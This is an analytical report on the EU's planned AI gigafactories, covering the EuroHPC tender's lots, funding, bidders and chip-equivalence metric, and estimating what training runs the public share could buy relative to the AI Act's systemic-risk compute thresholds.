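# EU AI gigafactories and the oversight of publicly trained systemic-risk models

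## Europe's AI Factories, the planned gigafactories and the rules for powerful models

AI gigafactories are very large computing centres that the European Union wants private consortia to build in its member states, with public bodies guaranteed to buy part of the computing time. At full size, each would have at least the computing power of 75,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Capacity is measured in "H100-equivalents", and newer chips count as more than one. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers, opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It had awarded none as of 6 December 2026, so any statement about models trained in them is conditional.

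EuroHPC JU already has a network of smaller centres, the AI Factories, built around public supercomputers. Separately, the EU's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Both policies apply if a European developer uses public computing time to train a model powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules, and somebody then has to find out whether that model is dangerous.

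### Training compute

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that this process takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26, which is ten times as much.

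For most language models a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only the active part counts. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With four times the parameters and four times the text, it would take about 10^26.

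One can also estimate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. Compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute also tracks ability, at least loosely. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers add parameters, data and the computation to match.

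Compute remains a rough measure. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and the count doesn't show what the developer put into the training data. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the strategy behind the gigafactories, the European Commission accepts that newer techniques have made models more efficient but holds that frontier models, the most capable of their time, still need vast computing capacity.

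### The AI Factories and JUPITER

An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre with a support service. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page lists 19 of them, plus 13 "antennas", which give users in countries or regions without a factory remote access to a factory's supercomputer. Start-ups and small firms get computing time and advice free of charge. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes each factory as a national one-stop shop, where start-ups, small firms and researchers can also get help preparing data and training staff.

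The largest machine in the network is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, which was inaugurated in September 2025. EuroHPC JU paid half of its cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), it has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and was the first European computer to reach one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second. In November 2026 it ranked fifth in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second European machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

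At one exaflop, 10^25 operations take about 116 days and 10^26 take a little over three years. These times are only illustrative, because the exaflop rating refers to the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and the same chips run much faster at the lower precision that suits AI training. EuroHPC JU advertises up to 80 exaflops for AI work, but that is a maximum under favourable conditions (8-bit numbers and tables of numbers with many zeros) and does not show how fast a real training run would be.

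EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) counts JUPITER as about 24,000 H100-equivalents and uses it as the benchmark for the most powerful existing AI Factory. By that measure, the smallest full-size gigafactory would be about three times as large.

Access to JUPITER matters as well as its speed, because climate researchers, physicists and AI developers all compete for time on it. Nicole Lemke and Catherine Schneider, of the think tank interface, describe the access rules in *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). The "fast lane" gives a user up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, a GPU hour being one AI chip working for one hour. A user running all of JUPITER's chips at once would use that up in about two hours. Larger allocations are available for up to a year, but the system suits many modest projects better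 than one enormous one.

Lemke and Schneider conclude that the AI Factories can support the training of mid-sized models. They cite a model with more than 30 billion parameters that the Latvian company Tilde trained on JUPITER and LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, and one with 70 billion that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a comparable public supercomputer with 10,752 chips. By comparison, Colossus, the private machine of the American company xAI, had 200,000 chips when Lemke and Schneider wrote. They also found that universities and research institutes dominate the consortia that run the factories, so the network suits public research better than commercial development. In the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU's governments likewise describe even the most advanced AI Factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range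 AI models", and give that as a reason to build something bigger.

### From InvestAI to the tender

The gigafactories, planned to be larger than the AI Factories, began as a funding pledge at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. There, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The plan set aside €20 billion of that for four gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). Von der Leyen likened them to a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.

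Two months later, on 9 April, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* raised the target to as many as five gigafactories and invited companies and investors to express interest. By the 20 June deadline, the Commission had received 76 responses, which proposed 60 sites in 16 member states and the purchase of at least three million processors. The Commission welcomed the result in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025), but the expressions of interest were not binding.

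The Commission had planned the formal call for the end of 2025, but EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories until the Council of the European Union amended its founding regulation on 16 January 2026. The amendment limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, requires participating states to contribute at least as much, and leaves the consortium to pay the rest. EuroHPC JU launched the call on 30 July. Its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives 12 November as the deadline for bids and early 2027 as the date for selection.

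The number of planned gigafactories rose from four to seven, while the minimum size fell from around 100,000 chips to 75,000 H100-equivalents for the smaller class. Bidders can reach that figure with far fewer physical chips if they buy recent ones. The purpose also widened. In February 2025 the Commission spoke of facilities specialised in training the most complex, very large models, whereas the 2026 regulation defines a gigafactory as a facility for the whole life of a model, including large-scale inference (running finished models for users). EuroHPC JU now expects a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which public authorities are an anchor customer, committing in advance to buy a share of the computing time for public-interest users. The consortium sells the rest to whomever it can, subject to security screening. This differs considerably from CERN, where member states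 pay for and govern the laboratory and physicists decide what to do with the machines.

### The AI Act's two tiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It divides them into two tiers. Every provider (whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name) must in principle keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which are those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the model secure. The trade publication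 Verdict summarises the risks as dangers to safety and fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both tiers. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amendment to the Act, described in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Among other changes, the amendment strengthens the AI Office and, according to the European Parliament's summary, commits the Commission to giving the Office adequate staff, money and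 technical resources.

All these duties fall on the model's provider. A gigafactory operator that only rents out chips is not a provider, and neither is a public body that pays for the computing time. So legal responsibility for a publicly trained model, one trained mainly on compute that public bodies paid for or allocated, would normally rest with the company, institute or consortium that put its name on it.

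### The argument in five premises

Together, these policies raise the worry that Europe is buying the means to train a very powerful model without building the means to check one. The argument for this worry has five premises, all disputed.

1. The machines will be large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's presumption. The full-size gigafactories look big enough on paper. But bidders need only build a smaller first phase to begin with, and public money for the expansion depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to adopt.

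2. A publicly backed developer will get enough time on the machines, and will use it for such a run. The 2026 regulation does allow free computing time for European projects that develop open frontier models, which EuroHPC JU would choose by competition. EuroHPC JU also wants consortia to offer undivided blocks of capacity for exceptionally large training jobs, though only on a best-efforts basis. Sceptics doubt the demand. In Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the digital policy group argues that the customers able to fill facilities of this size will probably include the big American cloud companies. It calls the programme a bet that European demand will not only grow but also come to need computing of this kind and scale.

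3. The resulting model will count as a systemic-risk model, and will deserve to. The legal half is the easier one, since 10^26 is well above the line. Whether the line is in the right place is another matter. Aldeota Global's *EU enforces AI Act for general-purpose models* (2025) relays comments by Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, and describes the threshold as debated and in need of calibration against data. A late European model could also be large by the Act's measure and still trail well behind the systems that American and Chinese companies already sell.

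4. Supervising such a model requires evaluation capacity that the EU lacks today. Evaluation capacity here means everything needed to test a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards: staff, methods, access to the model, computing power, secure facilities and legal powers. The EU now has the legal powers. The European Commission can also point to a year of technical compliance dialogues with the leading providers, most of whom have signed its code of practice. Zenner's point, as Aldeota Global reports it, was that effective enforcement depends on whether the AI Office can build up enough capacity and resources, and a promise of adequate resources does not settle that.

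5. The EU is not planning that capacity together with the compute. A defender of the programme could cite the regulation's selection criteria, which include "security and trustworthiness", and the public governance body that will oversee each gigafactory. The criterion concerns the quality of the computing service, however, and the governance body's listed powers of approval cover foreign access, ownership and changes of strategic purpose. Neither provides for testing what a model can do. The better reply is that model evaluation is the AI Office's job and was never going to appear in a tender for computing time, in which case the evidence for or against this premise has to come from the Office's own budget and plans.

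## What the gigafactory tender buys and when the machines would run

EuroHPC JU's tender specifications of 28 July 2026 divide each gigafactory project into two phases. A site needs to be barely larger than JUPITER in the first phase, and the second brings it up to gigafactory size. The EU has the money for the first phase but not yet for the second.

### Two lots and two phases

The tender has two lots, which are separate competitions. EuroHPC JU wants four medium projects from Lot 1 and three large ones from Lot 2.

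| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

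A Lot 1 project would start at about the size of JUPITER and a Lot 2 project at about 1.7 times that. If all seven consortia built only the minimum, they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in total in phase 1 and 600,000 after the expansion.

Consortia may build more than the minimum in either phase, but the EU won't pay more if they do. The power rules suggest that EuroHPC JU expects them to. Its phase 1 guidance for Lot 1 is 15 to 30 megawatts for at least 25,000 H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, the 120 megawatts of phase 2 would run 100,000 to 200,000, well above the minimum of 75,000. But bidders can argue for less power, so the rule doesn't guarantee a bigger machine.

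A consortium can spread a project over several sites, even in different countries. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, and a Lot 2 project can put the remaining 25,000 elsewhere. The largest site of a "large" gigafactory may therefore be no bigger than a medium gigafactory. If only one site in a multi-country project reaches full size, the EU divides its funding in proportion to the chips at each site. In the tender's example, a site with 40,000 chips gets four fifths of the money and a site with 10,000 gets one fifth.

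### What the public pays for

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. The consortium raises that money and owns and runs the site. The EU and the participating states buy computing time at a price agreed in advance and pay in instalments over five years. The EU's contribution is capped at 17 percent of the equipment bill, so if the states only match it, public purchases come to at most 34 percent. The consortium also has to cover land, buildings, electricity and staff, which aren't included in the equipment bill.

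Open Future points out that the 2026 regulation also allowed public bodies to contribute directly to the investment. A purchase leaves more of the risk with the consortium than a direct contribution would. Payments start only when the first machines are ready and have passed a technical audit, so a consortium may spend money for a year and a half before it receives any under the contract.

Because of the 17 percent cap, a Lot 1 consortium must spend about €590 million on computing equipment to collect the full €100 million in phase 1, and a Lot 2 consortium must spend about €1.2 billion to collect its €200 million. Over both phases, the EU could pay the seven projects €5 billion in total, but only if they spent about €29 billion on equipment alone. A Lot 2 consortium that built only the minimum would have to pay nearly €59,000 per H100-equivalent to qualify for the maximum payment. The EU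 will therefore pay less than the advertised sums unless the winners build well beyond the minimum.

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, contrasts this with the AI Factories, where EuroHPC JU and the national governments split the cost equally and the money went to national supercomputing centres. To Lockwood, the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private companies than a public resource. "Subsidy" is a little harsh, since the public gets computing time for its money, but the point about ownership is sound. After the five years, the consortium keeps the machine and the public has no guaranteed right to use it.

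Some owners will be public bodies. The members of the Spanish bid, for a project at Móra la Nova in Tarragona province, include the government of Catalonia and SETT, a technology investment company owned by the Spanish state (Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists all the members). Three other members, the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS and the bank Santander, would together hold 47 percent of the project company, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026).

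Foreign companies can also take part. EU interests must control the coordinator, which leads the consortium, and the entity that hosts the machines must have its legal seat in a member state. Other members may come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the United States.

### Three layers of service

EuroHPC JU wants more than hours on bare chips, and divides what it buys into three layers.

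Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, along with the software that schedules jobs across it. It suits expert teams that bring their own tools. Layer 2 adds a ready-made environment for building and training models, so researchers and developers don't have to look after the machines. Layer 3 provides finished AI as a service, mainly to public administrations and small firms. They can use models that are already running, or functions such as translation and document analysis. This layer also includes "trust" services, such as safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act.

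In the first contract, a Lot 1 gigafactory must divide the publicly bought time equally between Layer 2 and Layer 3. In Lot 2, the split is 60 percent for Layer 2 and 40 percent for Layer 3. Layer 1 counts as part of Layer 2, and public buyers pay the Layer 2 price for it. They may vary the split by up to 10 percent in the first contract and can renegotiate it in later ones.

A developer training a large model needs the first two layers and has little use for the third. So at the start, between two fifths and half of the public share will go to services that don't help anyone train a new model. Those services may well be the most useful part for public administrations, but buying them is an odd choice if the goal is a European frontier model.

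### Firm money and hoped-for money

The EU has up to €1 billion for phase 1, with €400 million for Lot 1 and €600 million for Lot 2. Matching money from the states brings the total to about €2 billion.

The larger figures in the press include phase 2. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) said that almost €10 billion was available, but only about a fifth of it was. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, was more accurate in reporting that the €30 billion call was backed by a commitment of only about €1 billion.

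The EU can provide its remaining €4 billion only if it adopts its 2028–2034 budget and the spending programmes under it, sets up a successor to EuroHPC JU, takes a formal financing decision and finds the money in each annual budget. The consortium must also meet the targets in its contract. EuroHPC JU can't award any of this money before 2028, and it describes the amounts as indicative.

The 2028–2034 budget, which the Commission proposed in July 2025, needs the unanimous agreement of the member states and the consent of the European Parliament. The tender leaves open both the source and the amount of the gigafactory money, pending those negotiations. Even if the budget is agreed on time, the money may arrive late. The regulation that set up EuroHPC JU in its present form dates from 13 July 2021, more than six months into the current budget period. A similar delay would push the first phase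 2 contracts into the second half of 2028.

National money is uncertain too. Eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But signing the agreement doesn't pay for an expansion. Spain and Portugal have pledged €200 million for phase 1, exactly what a Lot 2 project needs. For phase 2, Spain had secured another €50 million, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). If the EU paid its phase 2 maximum of €800 million, the two countries would need another €750 million to match it. The article's title indicates that they still had no agreement on the project in late October.

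### Deadlines and dates

In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for all bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC JU had done so after receiving no offers. The absence of bids in October is weak evidence about how many would arrive in December, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and a consortium with billions at stake has good reason to keep adjusting its prices and partners until the last days.

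On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 and left the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December. It said the extension would give all member states time to complete their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. For technical reasons, bidders in both lots had to resubmit any draft or finished bid already in the portal, and Lot 2 bidders had four weeks left to do so.

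The explanation is plausible, because many parliaments settle the next year's budget in the last months of the year. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, states can make a provisional commitment first if they confirm it six weeks before bids close. If that rule carries over to the new date, the Lot 1 states have until 24 December to confirm. The states' share in phase 1 is small compared with what private investors must raise, yet some governments couldn't promise it in time.

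Agence Europe reported that under the original timetable, construction would begin in 2027 and operation would start at most 18 months after signature. Lot 2 bids closed three weeks later than planned, and Lot 1 bids will close twelve weeks later. The table below assumes that EuroHPC JU signs the Lot 2 contracts at the end of June 2027 and the Lot 1 contracts three months after that. Only the bid deadlines are official.

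| Step | Rule in the tender | Lot 2 | Lot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids close | – | 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Contract signature | – | June 2027 (assumed) | September 2027 (assumed) |
| Latest start of operation | 18 months after signature | December 2028 | March 2029 |
| Full size, if phase 2 begins in January 2029 | at most 12 months after funds arrive and phase 2 formally begins | January 2030 | January 2030 |
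| End of phase 1 payments | five years after operation starts | December 2033 | March 2034 |

On these assumptions, Europe's first gigafactories would open in late 2028 or early 2029 at between a third and two fifths of their eventual minimum size. They could reach full size in early 2029 if money from the new budget arrived in the budget's first weeks, but 2030 is more realistic. A consortium could reach full size sooner by expanding with private money, which the tender allows. If the public funds never come, the 12-month period for the expansion doesn't start.

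A late phase 2 would also shorten the period when a site runs at full size. The main contract runs for six and a half years, with a year and a half for construction and five years for operation. If a site reaches full size only in 2030, public bodies will have about four years left to buy computing time on the complete machine.

### Who is bidding

EuroHPC JU had not published a list of Lot 2 bids by 6 December, so the only names available come from companies' announced plans and press reports.

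The Spanish project is the most visible. Its €200 million of national money and its December deadline suggest that it belongs to Lot 2. In September, Economía Digital said it was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. By mid-November, about two weeks before the deadline, the Catalan government had approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

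Germany has several contenders. Rhein-Zeitung named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it meant to bid as part of a consortium. The construction company Hochtief also put a group together, but Seyfferth (2026) reported on 4 December, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt, that the telecoms company Vodafone and the web-hosting and cloud company Ionos had left it. A builder can put up a data centre without such partners, but running a cloud service and finding customers for it is their kind of work. Hochtief may nonetheless have bid or may still do so.

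In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* on a group made up of the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage maker Skeleton. Agence Europe's list of countries for Lot 1 includes Finland, Denmark, Czechia, France and Poland. If the group plans its main site in one of these countries, it has until February to bid.

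Unlike the 76 expressions of interest in 2025, a bid commits a consortium to a price, a site and a binding expansion plan, so it was reasonable to expect far fewer bids.

### Will the market build it?

The Commission's first argument for this model is that seven gigafactories would cost around €30 billion, and the EU has €1 billion to spend before 2028. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes the public purchase of computing time as an anchor for much larger private investment. Companies that have to earn back their investment also have a reason to keep the machines busy and replace ageing chips. To give public buyers some protection, EuroHPC JU has capped the phase 2 price for a given amount of computing performance at the price in the original bid.

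Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, doubts that the planned public purchases are large enough. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that he called the tender disappointing in November. Höttges said public purchases were originally meant to fill 30 to 35 percent of the capacity, but because that share applies only to the computing part, the real figure would be 10 to 15 percent at most. Operators would also have to reserve 60 percent of their capacity for the public sector, he said, which would leave expensive machines idle. He added that Telekom's investors could not finance that at present and that the company had not decided to build.

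The first complaint fits the tender's figures. Public bodies pay up to 34 percent of the equipment cost, but the price of an hour of computing must also cover the building, electricity, staff and a profit. If these bring the total to about two to three and a half times the equipment cost, the public money buys 10 to 15 percent of the computing time. In phase 1, a Lot 1 consortium would receive at most €200 million from the EU and the matching states, or €40 million a year for five years, which is a modest guarantee for an investor weighing a project of €4 billion or more. EuroHPC JU also expects a discount for committing early.

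The second complaint fits the documents less well, because the tender's provisions on services and funding contain no 60 percent reserve. Under those provisions, public jobs will run alongside those of commercial customers. The number 60 does appear in them, as the Layer 2 share of the time that public bodies buy in Lot 2. Höttges may have meant another clause or misread this one. Höttges is also a possible bidder, with an interest in better terms.

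Telekom's own business offers some evidence of demand. Its AI data centre in Munich, which cost about €1 billion and opened in February 2026, has sold out. The company is doubling the number of chips there and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts, which is within the range that EuroHPC JU gives for the first phase of a Lot 1 project. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs the company's IT services arm, said there were enough prospective customers to fill another six or seven floors. He also said that money, land and even electricity are available, and that the hard part is finding enough paying users to recoup the investment.

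A full-size Lot 1 gigafactory would need at least six times the power of the expanded Munich site, and seven gigafactories could need customers at once. Most of the demand in Munich is also for work other than training frontier models. Daimler Truck uses the site to test vehicle functions faster, and Siemens and several smaller industrial and software firms are also customers. One German language model, Soofi, is trained there. A gigafactory could fill up with such work and make money without anyone training a frontier model in it.

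If there are too few European customers, a consortium can turn to the big cloud companies, and EuroHPC JU expects this to happen, at least at first. It accepts that these companies can help a gigafactory start quickly and cover its costs, but asks bidders for a plan to widen the customer base later. Large foreign customers may also run their part of the capacity on their own terms, outside the main sovereignty rules, although user screening covers the whole site. In March, well before the tender appeared, the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) pressed for European sovereignty in the choice of winners. The forum represents more than 3,000 European AI companies and supports the gigafactories as a way to avoid depending solely on foreign providers. Renting much of the space to American cloud companies would help the finances but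 work against that aim.

The chips will be largely American. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can get the hardware they need. A letter of intent is normally weaker than a supply contract, and it can't protect a buyer from a change in American export rules. Under the tender, a European-controlled software system is expected within four years of opening, while European chips are only encouraged. A European developer could still train a large model on American chips, but the timetable depends partly on American suppliers and the US government.

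Weak commercial demand could either reduce or increase the computing capacity available to a publicly backed developer. Investors who fear that machines will sit idle will build the minimum and wait, which leaves less capacity for everyone. But once a gigafactory is built, an operator with idle chips has a strong incentive to offer a single customer a very large block of them for several months.

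## How large a training run the machines and the public share allow

A large gigafactory at full size could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. With only the computing time that public bodies can afford at such a site in phase 1, spread evenly over five years, the same run would take more than two years. Both estimates come from one formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

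An H100 can do at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format common in training. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. Training uses only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, or restarting after a failure. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 does about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours.

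Forty percent is a reasonable assumption, though perhaps slightly generous. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, which works out to about 35 percent. EuroHPC JU sets bidders a target of more than 85 percent for chip utilisation during training, but this probably refers to a different measure. Monitoring software usually counts a chip as used whenever it is busy, even if it is mostly moving data.

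### Run times on a whole machine

The table shows how long a developer would need with every chip on the machine. The gigafactory sizes are the minimums in the tender.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 122 days | 163 days |
| Medium site, phase 1 | 25,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 156 days |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 7 days | 73 days | 98 days |
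| Medium site, full size | 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 52 days |
| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 39 days |

At its official exaflop rating, JUPITER would need 116 days for 10^25 instead of 12.

JUPITER, which Europe already owns, is fast enough to satisfy the first premise. It could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in four months if nobody else used it, but that is unlikely to happen. Even a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 7 million GPU-hours, 140 times the largest fast-lane allocation.

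The gigafactories may also be bigger than the minimum, since EuroHPC JU rewards size in scoring bids. A Lot 2 bidder gets 5 points for 40,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 25 points for 70,000. The points for the full-size machine rise in the same way between 100,000 and 200,000. Going from the minimum to the top of both scales adds 10 points out of 100 to the final score, which could decide a close contest. A site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would finish a 10^26 run in 15 days.

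The power requirement also suggests that a site could hold more than the required number of chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). At that rate, the 120 megawatts that EuroHPC JU wants from a full-size medium site would run about 58,000 of them. By the tender's conversion, that is about 262,000 H100-equivalents, three and a half times the required number. But a consortium can have power available without buying the chips to use it.

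### What an H100-equivalent measures

All these run times assume that an H100-equivalent computes as fast as an H100. For 16-bit training on newer chips, it is probably a good deal slower.

The tender's Annex 6 sets out how to convert other chips into H100-equivalents. The method first scores a chip in each number format, based on its arithmetic speed and how fast it can read its memory. It then takes a weighted average of these scores, with weights of 35 percent for 16-bit formats, 37.5 percent for 8-bit, 22.5 percent for 4-bit and 5 percent for 32-bit. Dividing the result by the H100's score of 501.08 gives the number of H100-equivalents.

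The 4-bit part of the total causes the problem. It makes up nearly a quarter of the total, and an H100 gets zero for it because the chip has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 reproduce the 501.08 to within 0.2 percent if the 4-bit entries are zero. Newer chips have the hardware and are extremely fast at 4-bit arithmetic, but developers use it mainly to run finished models.

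EuroHPC JU rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at 4.55 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip is probably worth nearer 2.5 H100s. If its advantage at 8 bits is also about 2.5, roughly 45 percent of its rating comes from 4-bit work. The next table shows the run times if a consortium builds the minimum entirely out of GB300s and a developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Official size (H100-equivalents) | GB300 chips needed | Real H100s' worth of 16-bit speed | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
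|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 5,500 | 13,700 | 213 days |
| 40,000 | 8,800 | 22,000 | 133 days |
| 75,000 | 16,500 | 41,200 | 71 days |
| 100,000 | 22,000 | 54,900 | 53 days |

Every run except JUPITER's takes 1.8 times as long as before. JUPITER's still takes 122 days because its chips are from the same generation as the H100. So a large gigafactory in phase 1, officially 1.7 times the size of JUPITER, could be slightly slower than JUPITER at this kind of training. The full-size sites would still complete a 10^26 run in under three months, so the first premise holds, but by a smaller margin.

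Consortia will probably be buying something newer than the GB300 by the time the sites open. EuroHPC JU rates the chips in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack at 7.26 each, so about 5,500 of them would meet the phase 1 minimum for a large site. If new chips improve mostly at 4 bits, the gap between a site's official size and its 16-bit training speed will widen.

The index has other oddities. A single B300, the same generation of chip as the GB300, is rated 3.02, below the older B200's 3.20. The 8,800 chips that count as 40,000 H100-equivalents in 72-chip racks would count as about 26,500 if the consortium installed them as single B300s. Annex 6 also calls for vendors of unlisted chips to report sustained speed, whereas the H100 baseline seems to rest on Nvidia's peak figures, so a vendor who followed the instructions strictly would get a lower rating than if its chip were treated like the H100. The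 formula also leaves out the network between chips, which matters a great deal when tens of thousands of them train one model. Expert evaluators assess the network and training benchmarks separately, as part of the technical score.

EuroHPC JU concedes that any such metric involves compromises, and bidders need a fixed rule to compete on equal terms. But this metric gives consortia a reason to prefer chips that excel at 4 bits, because they earn points for H100-equivalents and for a low price per H100-equivalent. That preference makes more sense for a facility that will mostly run finished models than for one meant to train them.

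### What the public share buys

A fast machine doesn't help a publicly backed developer who can use only a small part of it. In phase 1, the EU and the participating states could together spend up to €400 million over five years at one large site.

At an assumed price of €2.50 per H100-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about €175 million, or 44 percent of the €400 million. The full amount would buy 160 million hours, enough for 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Spread evenly over five years, those hours would keep about 3,650 of the 40,000 chips running continuously. Those chips would need 800 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP run.

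The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. This table gives the cost of a 10^26 run in millions of euros, with its share of the €400 million in brackets.

| Utilisation | €2.00 per hour | €2.50 per hour | €3.00 per hour | €3.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 187 (47%) | 234 (59%) | 281 (70%) | 328 (82%) |
| 40% | 140 (35%) | 176 (44%) | 211 (53%) | 246 (61%) |
| 50% | 112 (28%) | 140 (35%) | 169 (42%) | 197 (49%) |

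In every case the money covers one such run, and in seven of the twelve it covers two. But at a large site, 40 percent of the publicly bought hours go to Layer 3, the ready-made AI services, and aren't available for training. If both layers cost €2.50 an hour, that leaves 96 million hours of Layer 2, and a 10^26 run would use 73 percent of them. Layer 3 will probably cost more. In one of its worked examples, for an imaginary chip, EuroHPC JU prices Layer 2 at €2.50 an hour and Layer 3 at €3.50. At those prices, the same budget buys 83 million hours of Layer 2, and the run would use 85 percent of them.

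The public share is also split: the EU holds half, and each state manages and allocates the capacity it pays for, according to EuroHPC JU. At a large site, the EU's half of the Layer 2 time is 48 million hours, or about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither the EU nor a single host country could supply a 10^26 FLOP run from its own Layer 2 time in phase 1. They would have to pool their hours, which would leave very little for anyone else for five years.

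At a medium site, even pooling five years of Layer 2 time wouldn't be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The public budget there is half as large and half of the time goes to Layer 3, so the total is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still well over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A publicly funded run at the threshold would cost about €18 million, which is affordable at any of the seven sites, but one of 10^26 would be an extraordinary commitment.

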